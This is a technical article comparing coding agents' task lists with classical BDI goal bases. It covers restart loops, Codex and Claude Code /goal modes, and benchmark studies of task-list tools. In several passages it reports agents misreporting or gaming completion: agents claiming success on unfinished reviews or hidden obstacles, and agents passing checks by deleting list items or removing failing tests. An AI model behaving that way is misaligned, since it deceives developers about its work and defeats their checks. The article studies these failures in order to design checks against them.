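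The puzzle project shows the limit of judging tasks one at a time. PARC completed all 27 tasks but couldn't solve the large puzzles, where most of the possible improvement lay. Its total was only 21,000 moves below the default solution's 1,220,590. Each task had a reasonable result, but the combined result fell far short of the goal PARC was given, which was to build something that could win.

Orimo and colleagues write that the lithium project would almost certainly have failed without the assessments. This is their judgment from the logs, since they didn't run PARC without them. Their examples of corrected errors are good evidence that such checks catch mistakes, but don't show how often a simpler agent would have caught the same ones.

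### Restarting an agent that stops early

Checking items doesn't help if the agent stops before it reaches them. A developer can deal with this by putting a second loop around the agent's own:

```
while items are open and budget is left:
    start the agent with the goal and the open items
    wait until it stops, and subtract what it used
    check the items it has newly marked completed
    reopen any that fail the check
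    if no open item can move forward, report why and stop
```

The loop can end because every item is complete, the budget is spent, or an item can't move forward. The scaffold should record which happened, because all three look the same to a developer who finds the agent idle.

The simplest version is the "Ralph Wiggum" loop, named after a character in *The Simpsons*. *Codex CLI Goal Mode* describes it as a developer repeatedly launching an agent at the same task. A short script can do this, starting a new session with the same prompt each time. The agent then has to work out where it left off from saved files, such as a task list or feature list. A script that restarts the agent a fixed number of times may continue long after the limiter works.

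Restarting also makes sense only if the agent stopped too early. OpenAI points out that a Codex run may end with a question for the user. If the agent asks whether to limit requests per user or per network address and is restarted automatically, it has to guess the answer.

Claude Code's Stop hook runs whenever the agent finishes responding, and can keep it working in the same session. The hook does this by blocking the stop and giving a reason, such as "'Document it' is still pending", which the model receives as its next instruction. After eight consecutive blocks, Claude Code lets the agent stop anyway. The count resets whenever the agent calls a tool, so the cap applies only when the agent keeps responding without calling one. An agent that keeps rerunning the same failing test command never reaches it.

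Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a built-in version of this hook. The developer types /goal followed by a condition, such as "all limiter tests pass and no other test file is modified". Each time the agent stops, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation. If it judges that the condition is not yet met, the agent continues, with the model's reason as guidance. If it judges that the condition is met or impossible, the goal ends.

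This evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it can accept a test result that appears in the conversation even if the agent changed the limiter after the test. Anthropic therefore recommends stating a check in the condition, such as a test command that must succeed. A developer who needs firmer proof can write a Stop hook that runs the command itself.

### Codex's goal mode

OpenAI added its own /goal command to Codex on April 30, 2026. According to *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026), Codex keeps working until it judges that it has met the goal or until it has spent its token budget. The feature consists mostly of two prompts that the scaffold inserts when the agent would otherwise stop, one for continuing and one for when the budget runs out. *Codex CLI Goal Mode* reports that the feature became a default on May 21.

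OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the text of the goal is both the first prompt and the test for completion. Before closing a goal, the model must do a "completion audit" (Vaughan, 2026, *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*), in which it lists the requirements and looks for evidence of each in the current files, command output and test results. For the rate limiter, the model must find a test of the 101st request, not just confirm that the test suite passes.

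In Codex, the model can inspect the files, but it audits its own work. Claude Code has a separate model check the work, but that model depends on what the working agent has put in the conversation. A separate evaluator that could read the files and run the tests, as in Anthropic's three-agent design, would avoid both problems but cost more.

In Codex, the model can mark a goal only as complete or blocked, according to *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a Chinese-language analysis of the source code. The scaffold assigns a separate status when the token budget runs out, so an unfinished goal doesn't look like a success.

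Compaction can cause an agent to close a goal too soon by removing the instruction to do an audit. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI /goal*, cites a bug report in which a long-running goal lost its continuation prompt, which contains that instruction, after compaction. Vaughan recommends running several smaller goals in sequence.

OpenAI's *Follow a goal* suggests treating a goal as a background task that the user doesn't need to monitor. OverclaimBench gives a reason for more caution, because its GPT-5.6 agents, which ran in Codex, claimed to have finished or didn't mention the missing work in most of the reviews they left incomplete. Those runs didn't use goal mode, and the audit may well reduce the problem, but OpenAI's guide doesn't report how often Codex closes a goal too early.

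### Impossible items and items that disappear

A loop that continues until every item is complete has no good way to handle an item that can't be completed. Suppose the limiter's tests need a database the agent has no permission to use. If each attempt takes 50,000 tokens and the budget is two million, the loop will make 40 attempts and finish with the same item open. Stopping after three attempts without progress would save 1.85 million tokens.

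The agent also has an incentive to make an item look complete. Smyth and colleagues cite an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026), who made tasks impossible with broken tools or missing files and found that agents concealed the obstacle and reported success. A "blocked" status lets the agent stop without falsely claiming success. But the agent can also use it to avoid work that is merely difficult, which is presumably why Codex sets strict conditions for using it. Classical agent theory also has rules for when an agent may give up a goal.

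If the scaffold only counts open items, the agent can also pass the check by deleting "Test it". Or it can change the item to "Write tests", which it has already done, and mark it completed. Claude Code's completion hook would run the tests in the second case but not the first, because deleting an item doesn't mark it completed.

A developer could close this gap with another hook, because Claude Code can run a script before any tool call and block the call. The script could reject updates that delete an item or change its text. This would also block legitimate changes, such as deleting "Document it" after a colleague takes over the documentation. For short lists, it is probably better to ask the developer to confirm deletions. In an unattended run, the scaffold could save the original list and show what changed at the end.

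Keeping the goal separate from the list gives better protection. In both versions of /goal, the developer sets a condition, and the evaluation uses that condition regardless of what happens to the individual items. The condition has the same role as the compound goal in a STRIPS stack. However, the developer has to include everything important in it. If the condition mentions only passing tests, the agent can satisfy it by removing the tests that fail.

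### Longer runs and real progress

Restart loops make agents run longer. Schultz, in */goal*, describes a Codex run of nearly 16 hours that brought a large Python program to 100 percent unit test coverage. Coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests, suits a goal because it is easy to measure. But a test can run a line without checking its result, so the limiter could have complete coverage and still enforce the wrong limit.

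An agent on a long run can also concentrate on the easiest part of a goal. The security company Trail of Bits used goal mode to look for bugs in open-source software. Its engineers report in *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) that when a goal included both finding bugs and reaching high coverage, the agent did one far better than the other. In zlib, a data compression library, the agent kept returning to the same part of the code. The engineers now give each agent one outcome to achieve.

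More rounds don't always improve the result, even with an evaluator. When Rajasekaran had the generator and evaluator design websites over 5 to 15 rounds, the scores generally rose and then levelled off. The code tended to become more complex, and Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

The number of items that newly pass an outside check after each restart is a better measure of progress on a task list than hours or tokens. If the second restart produces a working test of the 101st request, the loop is doing useful work. If five more restarts produce only reworded items and longer reports, the developer should stop the agent and look at what is blocking it.

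## How closely a task list resembles a classical goal base

The items on a task list are usually actions, such as "Write the limiter", and an agent can carry out an action without getting the intended result. For example, one day's commands for NASA's Sojourner rover, which landed on Mars in 1997, were to back up to a rock named Soufflé, place its spectrometer on the rock, take measurements, and drive on to another rock. But the rover didn't position itself correctly, so the spectrometer collected no useful data, and the rover couldn't return to Soufflé.

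*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) retells this incident and shows how a rover's program could store the intended result instead. Its goal for the rock Soufflé succeeds only when the rover has explored it, and fails if dusk comes first. A classical goal base stores such results, each of which the program can test.

### Goals to do and goals to be

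de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, distinguish a goal-to-do, which is a sequence of actions, from a goal-to-be, which describes a state of the world. They also call the second kind a declarative goal. Logical theories of agents were about goals-to-be, but the early agent programming languages had only goals-to-do, such as the intentions in AgentSpeak.

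Most of this research belongs to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, traces the tradition to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of humans as planning agents. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned that account into a formal logic, and others turned it into programming frameworks. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it wants, and intentions are what it actually pursues. In a program, a belief is a statement in a database, and it can be false.

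Perform goals and achieve goals lead to different behaviour even when their wording is similar. *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an agent that receives the same goal three times. If it is a perform goal, such as running the test suite, the agent does the work three times. If it is an achieve goal, such as having all the tests pass, the agent may need to act only once, because the other two copies are then already satisfied.

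### The two databases of a GOAL agent

De Boer and colleagues designed a programming language, GOAL, around goals-to-be. A GOAL agent has a belief base, Σ, and a goal base, Γ, which are both sets of logical statements. Together they form the agent's mental state, which must meet four conditions:

1. The beliefs in Σ don't contradict one another.
2. No goal in Γ follows from Σ.
3. No goal in Γ contradicts itself.
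4. If a goal in Γ implies another statement, and that statement also meets conditions 2 and 3, then it is in Γ too.

Because of the second condition, an agent can't have a goal that it already believes to be true. A completed goal is therefore no longer in the goal base, so GOAL doesn't need a "completed" status.

An ordinary action changes the agent's beliefs, and the program then updates the goals to match:

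new Γ = old Γ, minus every goal that follows from the new Σ

Suppose an agent working on a rate limiter starts with the goal "the limiter works and is documented". By condition 4, "the limiter works" and "the limiter is documented" are also goals. When a test result adds "the limiter works" to the belief base, the program removes that goal and keeps the other two. The removal is automatic, so the agent doesn't have to remember to mark the goal as done.

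Goals affect what the agent does through rules that combine them with beliefs. In the paper's example, a shopping agent has the goal of having bought two books. One of its rules, slightly simplified, is:

```
B(in_cart(book)) and G(bought(book))  ->  do(pay_cart)
```

The agent may pay for a book if it believes the book is in its cart and has the goal of having bought it. The rules don't specify the order in which the agent finds the books or whether it buys them together.

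A program can also change its goals directly. The adopt action adds a goal, but it isn't available if the goal contradicts itself or the agent already believes the goal is true. The drop action removes every goal that implies a given statement. If a colleague takes over the documentation, dropping "the limiter is documented" also removes the combined goal, because that goal can't be met without documentation. The goal "the limiter works" stays.

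GOAL doesn't check whether goals are compatible. An agent can have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the movies, since it can achieve one after the other. For the same reason, having two separate goals is weaker than having a single goal that both are true at once. This distinction matters when later work undoes an earlier result.

### When an agent may give up a goal

By default, a GOAL agent drops a goal if and only if it believes it has achieved that goal. De Boer and colleagues call this "blind commitment". The agent will pursue an impossible goal forever unless the programmer adds a rule for dropping it.

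Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, had already described a less stubborn form of commitment, the persistent goal. *Cohen and Levesque* (1994), an online summary of their theory, gives the definition in two parts. An agent has a persistent goal that p if:

1. It has the goal that p eventually becomes true, and it believes that p isn't true now.
2. Before it drops the goal, it must believe either that p has been satisfied or that p never will be.

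Finishing a plan isn't a reason to drop a persistent goal, and neither is failing at one. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues (2002), in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, built this separation into a programming construct, Goal(s, P, f). It means "achieve s using the set of plans P, and fail if f becomes true". The program runs roughly this loop:

```
until s or f is true:
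    choose a plan from P whose condition holds
    run it, stopping at once if s or f becomes true
```

Their example is a hungry cat that plans to jump onto a chair and from there onto a table with food on it. Someone moves the chair after the first jump, so the plan fails, but the goal remains and the cat plans a new route along a shelf. If it finds food on the shelf, it has reached its goal and abandons the rest of the plan. If someone had moved the food instead of the chair, the cat would have completed its original plan and reached an empty table, but the goal would remain because s would still be false.

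An ordinary task list is most likely to mislead in the case of the empty table. All four items for the rate limiter can be complete while the service still accepts every request, and no entry in the list records this failure. Claude Code's /goal command is much closer to Winikoff and colleagues' construct, because the developer's condition corresponds to s and a verdict that the condition is impossible to meet corresponds to f. The main difference is that a model judges both by reading the conversation.

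*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 50 planning tasks written in ordinary language, ten of which were impossible. Each task had a hidden formal model that determined which actions were possible and whether any plan could work. Across 1,800 runs, the agents recognised an impossible task in fewer than 10 percent of the runs where they faced one. They almost never declared a solvable task impossible. The agents behaved as if they were blindly committed to their goals, although their instructions allowed them to give up. Newer agents may do better, since one of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is far behind current models.

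Winikoff and colleagues also require an agent's goals to be consistent with one another, which GOAL doesn't. A program can check this by comparing the conditions and resource needs of a new goal and its subgoals with those of existing goals. Suppose 50 units of energy are available, a new goal needs 20, and an existing goal has two subgoals that each need 25. The new goal and one subgoal need 45 units together, but the new goal and both subgoals need 70, so the program has to add up a goal's needs across all its subgoals before comparing them.

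### Maintenance goals

An achievement goal ends when its condition becomes true, but a maintenance goal requires a condition to stay true. Harland and colleagues describe a rover with a maintenance goal of keeping its battery at 10 percent or more. If the charge falls below that level, the program adopts a recovery goal of reaching 30 percent. If it predicts that the charge will fall below 10 percent, it adopts a preventative goal of reaching 60 percent. The maintenance goal remains throughout and ends only if the battery fails.

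A coding agent has many conditions that must hold throughout a job. Tests that passed before the job should still pass, and the agent shouldn't break the request handler while adding the limiter. A task list has no natural place for these conditions. If the model adds "Keep the existing tests passing" as an item, it has to either leave the item in progress for the whole job, which conflicts with the usual rule of one active item, or mark it completed while it still applies.

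### The life cycle of a goal

Harland and colleagues define the states that a goal can pass through:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | The agent is considering the goal, and no plan is running |
| Monitoring | The program is watching the condition of a maintenance goal |
| Active | The agent is pursuing the goal |
| Suspended | The agent has paused the goal and may resume it |
| Aborting | The program is cleaning up before it removes the goal |

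The earlier version by Thangarajah and colleagues has a "waiting" state instead of "monitoring" and treats aborting as a stage within other states. Neither version has a state for completed goals, because the program removes goals when they succeed.

The labels resemble those of a task list, but here each change of state also makes the program act. When the agent suspends a goal, a procedure pauses any plans for it. When the agent resumes the goal, a second procedure checks whether the old plan still makes sense or whether to start again. In a task list, returning "Write the limiter" to pending changes only the label.

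The life cycle also separates dropping a goal from aborting it. A program drops a goal by discarding it and its plans immediately, but before aborting one it runs any clean-up the programmer has defined, such as telling mission control that the rover is abandoning an experiment. Deleting an item from a coding agent's list is closer to dropping, since the half-written limiter stays in the project unless the model removes it.

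Thangarajah and colleagues illustrate the states with three robots searching for survivors of an air crash. When the robot Alpha finds a survivor, it suspends its search, calls the robot Bravo to help carry the survivor to the base, and then resumes searching. Later, Alpha sets out to help Bravo with another survivor, but Bravo reports that the survivor is already at the base, so Alpha aborts that goal and returns to its search. A task list could record these events, but only if the model updated it each time.

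### The two stores side by side

The middle column of this table combines features of several classical designs, and no single language has all of them. For example, GOAL has no suspended state, and the original AgentSpeak has no declarative goals.

| | Classical goal base | Task list |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A state to reach, written as a logical statement | Usually an action, written in ordinary words |
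| Achievement condition | The goal follows from the agent's beliefs | None in the basic tools, only a status label |
| Consistency check | The program rejects goals that contradict themselves, and in some designs goals that conflict with others | Some tools check the format, but none checks the meaning |
| Selection | The program picks a rule or plan whose conditions hold | The model chooses, often in list order |
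| Suspension | A separate state with procedures for pausing and resuming | Usually no such status |
| Failure | A failure condition that the program can test | Usually no such status, so the model leaves, rewords or deletes the item |
| Commitment | The program keeps the goal until it is achieved or, in most designs, impossible | The model can delete or rewrite an item at any time |
| When the plan runs out | The goal remains, and the program tries again | The item stays open or becomes completed, depending on the model |

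Some task lists resemble a classical goal base more closely than others. Anthropic's feature list for long-running agents describes outcomes and how to check them, and the instruction not to remove entries is a form of commitment.

The coding-agent engine in *Sema Code* (2026) keeps the text of its task items more stable than most do. Models often reword an item when they resend the list, for example from "Refactoring auth module" to "Refactor authentication module". If the new list contains only known identifiers, the engine updates the statuses and keeps the original text. This stops an item's meaning from drifting through small rewordings, although its purpose in *Sema Code* is to give users a steady display. The engine doesn't test whether the work behind a status succeeded.

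### A test that passes and later fails

The limiter item looks like this in a task list:

```
id:       2
subject:  "Write the limiter"
status:   in_progress
```

As a declarative goal in the form used by Winikoff and colleagues, it could be:

```
Goal( limiter_works,
      {write_limiter, repair_limiter},
      no_permission_to_edit )
```

Here `limiter_works` becomes a belief when a test shows that the service accepts 100 requests in a minute and refuses the next one. The goal has two plans, one for writing the limiter and one for repairing it. The goal fails if the agent isn't allowed to edit the code.

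Suppose the agent writes the limiter, the test passes, and the agent starts on the documentation. While doing so, it tidies the request handler and breaks the limiter. The table tracks three records of this job: a task list and two goal bases that follow GOAL's rules, one with separate goals for the limiter and the documentation and the other with a single combined goal.

| Event | Task list | Two separate goals | One combined goal |
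|---|---|---|---|
| The test passes | The model marks item 2 completed | The program drops "the limiter works" | The combined goal stays |
| The agent breaks the limiter | No change | No change | No change |
| The test runs again and fails | No change unless the model reopens the item | The belief changes, but the goal is gone | "The limiter works" is a goal again |
| The agent finishes the documentation | Every item is completed | The goal base is empty | The combined goal remains |

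With two separate goals, the goal base does no better than the task list. Each goal is true at some point, so the program correctly drops it, and the agent finishes with a broken limiter. The programmer could add a rule to adopt the goal "the limiter works" again after a failed test, but would have to foresee the need for it. GOAL allows such a rule because, after the failed test, the agent no longer believes that the limiter works.

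The combined goal avoids the error because the agent never believed both halves were true at the same time. Once the test fails, condition 4 requires "the limiter works" to be in the goal base again, since the combined goal still implies it. GOAL's update formula only removes goals, so an implementation must recompute the implied goals after each action. The compound goal at the bottom of a STRIPS stack provides the same protection.

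A maintenance goal to keep the limiter working until the developer accepts the change would be better still. A failed test would immediately trigger a recovery goal, even after the documentation is finished. With the combined goal, the program drops the goal as soon as both halves are true together, so it won't respond if the limiter breaks later.

All of these designs depend on the test running again. If the agent finishes the documentation without rerunning the test, the belief base still contains "the limiter works", so the program treats the combined goal as met and drops it. A maintenance goal doesn't help, because it is checked against the agent's beliefs and not the service itself.

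### Two readings of a task list

One can read a task list as an informal goal base. It persists while the agent works, its statuses separate finished from unfinished work, and the model uses it to choose what to do next. On this reading, the missing logic matters little because the model supplies it. After a test fails, the model can reopen an item or add "Fix the limiter" without a predefined rule, and it can infer the purpose of "Write the limiter" even though the item doesn't mention the result.

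On the other reading, a task list is only a record of a plan. The mapping of BDI concepts onto modern agents in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) supports this reading. Beliefs correspond to the world state and memory, desires to goals and constraints, and intentions to active plans and queued tool calls. A list of steps for adding a rate limiter fits best under intentions, while the goal is in the developer's request.

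Fan and Lan (2026) argue for a stricter test in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*. A task field in an agent's software is equivalent to a BDI intention, in their view, only if the software records why the commitment is still active and which event allows the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it. They also rate how fully modern systems implement classical mechanisms, on a scale from 0 to 4. Their example of level 2 is a stored record of an intention that doesn't automatically control what the agent does, and an ordinary task list fits that description. A scaffold that blocks the agent from stopping while items are open would probably reach level 3, where a defined trigger causes a defined action.

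The strongest evidence on whether the model can supply the missing logic comes from *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026). Its experiment gave agents multi-step projects that changed partway through. A program tracked the state of each project and advanced it only when it received verifiable proof that a step had been carried out. The experiment then varied how this state reached the agent:

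- The agent saw only the raw transcript.
- The agent saw the exact state as a text checklist.
- The program gave the agent directions on every turn.
- The program refused any action that violated the state.

The checklist in this experiment was better than a normal task list because a program kept it accurate. Even so, the two open-weight models failed to manage the life cycle of their tasks from text alone, regardless of project size. Reasoning on every turn fixed this only for a frontier model. Results for the first three methods improved with more capable agents.

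Describing a task list as a goal base is more accurate for strong models than for weak ones. A capable model can treat a list of actions as a set of goals, but a weaker one may fail to do so even when every item's status is correct. Unlike a goal base, a task list therefore has no fixed meaning, since the same list can work as a goal base with one model and as little more than a note with another.

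Classical agents can also be wrong about what they have achieved, because a goal base guarantees only that an agent's goals agree with its beliefs, not that its beliefs agree with the world. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) makes the same distinction for language-model agents, separating the state of the environment (what is true) from the agent's working state (its current picture of the environment). Sojourner's problem could have occurred with a declarative goal too, if its program had recorded "explored Soufflé" as soon as the arm stopped moving.

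### What executable checks can fix

A completion hook that ran a separate test for each item would give the task list an achievement condition like a goal base's. The fourth method in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* went further by blocking actions that broke the rules. Its results were about the same for weaker and stronger agents, because the rules were enforced whether or not the agent tried to obey them. The results depended on whether the program had correctly translated the original instructions into the state it enforced.

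That translation can introduce new errors. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) studies agents that turn a user's request into a formal goal before choosing tools, and describes a failure called wrong-goal execution. Every step is valid and the agent reaches the goal it inferred, but the user wanted something else. For example, a developer who asks for "a limit of 100 requests a minute" might mean 100 for each user or 100 for the whole service. If the agent infers the wrong one, it can write a precise test, pass it, and drop the goal. *GIST-CMTF* ranks the possible goals by confidence and recommends asking the user when the request is ambiguous.

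A check also has no effect until something runs it, and agents don't reliably inspect the results of their own actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested the same models offline and online. Offline, a model wrote a complete plan from a description of the task. Online, an agent could look at the current state between actions, but one impossible action ended the run. The best offline system solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks, and the best online system solved 40 percent.

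The online test shouldn't have been harder than the offline one, because an agent could have fetched the description, written a full plan, and then carried it out without looking again. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, given enough steps, this strategy would do at least as well as offline planning. The shortfall therefore came from how the agents behaved. They changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed runs ended with an action that wasn't possible at that point.

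This is a good argument for having the scaffold, rather than the model, run the checks. To work like a maintenance goal, a test has to run after every change that could affect its result. If the limiter's test takes 30 seconds and the agent makes 40 edits after first passing it, rerunning it after every edit adds 20 minutes to the job. Running it only after changes to the request handler and at the end would take much less time, but would catch some failures late.

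Executable checks therefore close much of the gap for items like "Write the limiter", whose result a program can test, but they help less with "Document it", which no test can fully cover. The agent also can't use them to decide when to give up, since a failing test looks the same whether the problem is difficult or impossible. A separate failure condition can help with foreseen obstacles, such as a missing permission.

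### BDI agents that use language models

Some researchers instead start with a BDI agent and add a language model. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* proposes letting the model suggest beliefs and draft plans, while the surrounding software adopts, monitors and revises them by explicit rules. For the rate limiter, the model would write the code and suggest the belief that the limiter works, but the software would adopt that belief only after a test.

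*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, an architecture in which beliefs and the conditions for using a plan are ordinary sentences. To choose a plan, the agent uses a language model trained to compare sentences, which checks whether the plan's condition follows from the agent's beliefs. This makes the agent's state easier to read and saves the programmer from translating it into logic, but it weakens the main advantage of a goal base. In GOAL, "follows from" has an exact meaning, so the program always drops the right goals for its beliefs. A language model can wrongly infer "the limiter works" from "the limiter is written".

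BDI researchers see a wider gap. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) argues that classical work represented beliefs, goals and commitments explicitly, whereas current agents rely on large-scale learning without comparable formal clarity. Fan and Lan's review found a more mixed picture across ten older architectures, eight general agent frameworks and 42 specialised systems. Some BDI hybrids had explicit beliefs, verified plans and ways to detect when an agent departs from its intended task. But no system combined ways to continue, reconsider, delegate, suspend and abandon a commitment in a form that other agents could reuse. The ratings are provisional because a single coder made them, and the review covers only systems published by July 2026.

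Adding these features to a task list may not require a new kind of agent. In *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge (2006) addressed a similar problem in AgentSpeak by showing that programmers could define several types of declarative goal with patterns of ordinary plans. A coding agent could similarly have a check for each testable item. The scaffold would run the check after relevant changes and reopen the item if it failed. The developer would still have to decide which results matter enough to test, which may take longer than looking at the code if the job has only four short steps.

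## Experiments on completion, effort and cost

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most detailed test of a task list so far. The researchers ran four models in a scaffold with a list tool, then repeated the tasks without the tool, its instructions or its reminders. On one of the two benchmarks, the weakest model solved almost twice as many tasks with the list. The two strongest models solved about as many as before, at roughly two-thirds of the cost.

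Other groups have found smaller benefits, and in one experiment the list lowered the success rate on hard problems.

### Four models with and without a list

Three of the models belong to Nvidia's Nemotron-3 family and have 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters. The fourth, Mistral-Medium-3.5, has 128 billion and gives some idea of whether a pattern holds outside the Nemotron family. Each model attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. A run could last up to 300 turns, with a context window of 128,000 tokens.

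| Benchmark and model | Success without list | Success with list | Cost per task without list | Cost per task with list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified: Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| SWE-bench Verified: Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| SWE-bench Verified: Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified: Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |
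| Terminal-Bench 2.1: Nemotron-3 30B | 9.0% | 13.5% | $0.08 | $0.14 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% | 28.1% | $0.38 | $0.28 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: Nemotron-3 550B | 46.1% | 44.9% | $2.52 | $2.43 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 39.3% | 37.1% | $3.71 | $2.22 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the 30B model solved 58 more tasks with the list. This added about $35 to the benchmark's total cost, or 60 cents for each extra task solved. The 550B model solved ten fewer tasks but cost about $490 less to run, and Mistral solved two fewer but cost about $755 less. The 120B model did worst, solving 13 fewer tasks and costing 36 percent more.

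The choice of model mattered much more than whether it had a list. The 120B model without a list solved 46.6 percent of the tasks, far more than the 30B model solved with a list, and it cost 25 cents per task.

Of the eight differences in success, only the 30B model's gain on SWE-bench Verified was statistically significant. Fan and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one version solved and the other didn't. If the two versions disagreed on 100 of the 500 tasks, the split would have to be at least 61 to 39, a difference of 4.4 percentage points, to reach the usual threshold, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. The test could therefore easily miss a real loss of two points. Terminal-Bench has too few tasks for the test to detect even effects larger than that. The 30B model's gain of 4.5 points there comes from four tasks.

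The small differences can also be compared with the effect of an unrelated change. Fan and colleagues tried four methods of shortening the context at the same window size, always with the list on. Across these methods, the 550B model's success on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 65.2 to 67.4 percent, so a two-point loss is not unusual. The cost savings on that benchmark look real, because they are larger than the variation between methods. The 550B model cost $2.33 to $2.64 per task with the list and $3.31 without it, while Mistral cost $3.10 to $3.26 with the list and $4.65 without it.

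Mistral's 40 percent saving on Terminal-Bench is less consistent. With the other three methods of shortening the context, Mistral cost between $3.65 and $4.16 per task with the list, about the same as without it.

### Where the runs stopped

The trajectories show why the same list made one model more expensive and others cheaper. These are the results for SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Median turns without list | Median turns with list | Runs ending without an edit, no list | Runs ending without an edit, with list |
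|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 5 | 40 | 68.6% | 27.8% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 27 | 33 | 15.6% | 24.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 108 | 74 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68 | 53 | 2.0% | 1.2% |

In 58.4 percent of its runs without the list, the 30B model stopped almost immediately, while it was still looking for the relevant code. With the list, that share fell to 10.4 percent, and most runs lasted long enough for the model to attempt a fix.

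The list helped the 30B model solve more tasks by getting it to edit code in more runs, though a smaller share of those runs succeeded. Without the list, the model edited code in about 157 runs and solved 68 tasks, a success rate of 43 percent among those runs. With the list, it edited code in about 361 runs and solved 126 tasks, or 35 percent. The additional runs with edits may have been on harder tasks, which would explain the lower rate.

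This is good evidence that a list can make an agent more persistent, but it doesn't show that the agent needs the list itself. When the list was on, the scaffold also prompted the model before every turn. A fixed message telling the model to keep working until it had edited and tested the code might have had much the same effect, but Fan and colleagues didn't test one.

The explanation fits the 120B model less well. More of its runs ended without an edit when it had the list, although some of that increase may be chance. With the list on, the share of runs that ended without an edit ranged from 16.6 to 24.4 percent across the methods of managing context.

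For the two strongest models, the list mainly shortened the period after the first edit. Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the purpose of each turn, and its labels matched human annotators' labels about 94 percent of the time. Most of the turns that disappeared were checks on code the agent had already changed. The agent apparently had a clearer stopping point once every item was complete.

Fan and colleagues call these checks redundant. The small change in success supports this, but some of the checks may have been useful. For the three stronger models, success was lower with the list in five of six comparisons and the same in the sixth.

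Removing late turns saves more than removing early ones, because the agent rereads its whole history on every turn. For the 550B model on SWE-bench Verified, the list cut the average number of turns by 24.3 percent and the average input per call by 12.4 percent. Together, these imply a reduction in total input of about

1 − (0.757 × 0.876) ≈ 34 percent

which is close to the 30 percent fall in cost. The tokens that the list itself used were much less important than the turns it prevented.

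On Terminal-Bench, the list lengthened runs that would have stopped too early and shortened very long ones. For the 30B model, the lengthening outweighed the shortening and raised the cost by 75 percent. For the 550B model, the list changed the cost by less than 4 percent.

Fan and colleagues ran each task only once in each setting, so they couldn't measure how much an agent's results vary between runs. They tested only one list design, with one set of prompts and one window size. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects, and none of the four models is among the leading public ones.

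### A list that lowered success on hard problems

Szeider found a less favourable result with CP-Agent, which solves constraint problems. Solving one means finding values that satisfy a set of rules, such as a basketball schedule in which no team plays twice on the same day. The agent writes the rules as a Python program, and a solver searches for an answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already solved all 101 problems in the collection, so a list could not increase the number it solved. Szeider therefore used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 20 problems that Sonnet had solved quickly and 20 that had taken it longer. The agent attempted each problem three times with the list tool and three times without it.

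On the easy problems, successes rose from 59 to 60 out of 60 runs, while average token use nearly tripled, from 15,000 to 44,000. The average time rose from 18 to 38 seconds. On the hard problems, successes fell from 52 to 45. The table shows the eight hard problems where the number of successes changed, under Szeider's short names for them:

| Problem | Successes without list, of 3 | Successes with list, of 3 | Average tokens without list | Average tokens with list |
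|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| crossfig | 0 | 2 | 1,986,000 | 1,592,000 |
| sports | 0 | 1 | 112,000 | 712,000 |
| progressive | 1 | 2 | 201,000 | 730,000 |
| basketball | 3 | 0 | 752,000 | 181,000 |
| crew | 3 | 0 | 80,000 | 137,000 |
| wolf_goat | 3 | 0 | 62,000 | 286,000 |
| crypta | 3 | 2 | 43,000 | 297,000 |
| mario | 3 | 2 | 243,000 | 291,000 |

Szeider suggests that the list gives structure to long problem-solving but can also distract the agent from finding a solution. For a few problems, the token counts suggest a more specific explanation. With the list, the agent used several times as many tokens on "sports" and "progressive" and succeeded more often, much as the 30B Nemotron model did when its runs became longer. On "basketball", it used only a quarter as many tokens and failed every time, so it may have stopped too soon. Szeider's explanation better fits "wolf_goat", a puzzle about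 ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, because the agent used more than four times as many tokens and still failed.

The fall from 52 to 45 is weaker evidence than it looks, because three attempts at the same problem aren't independent. Results were worse with the list on five hard problems and better on three. If the list made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 73 percent of the time. In another test in the same paper, Haiku 4.5 solved the basketball problem once in three attempts, so its three successes without the list may have been partly luck.

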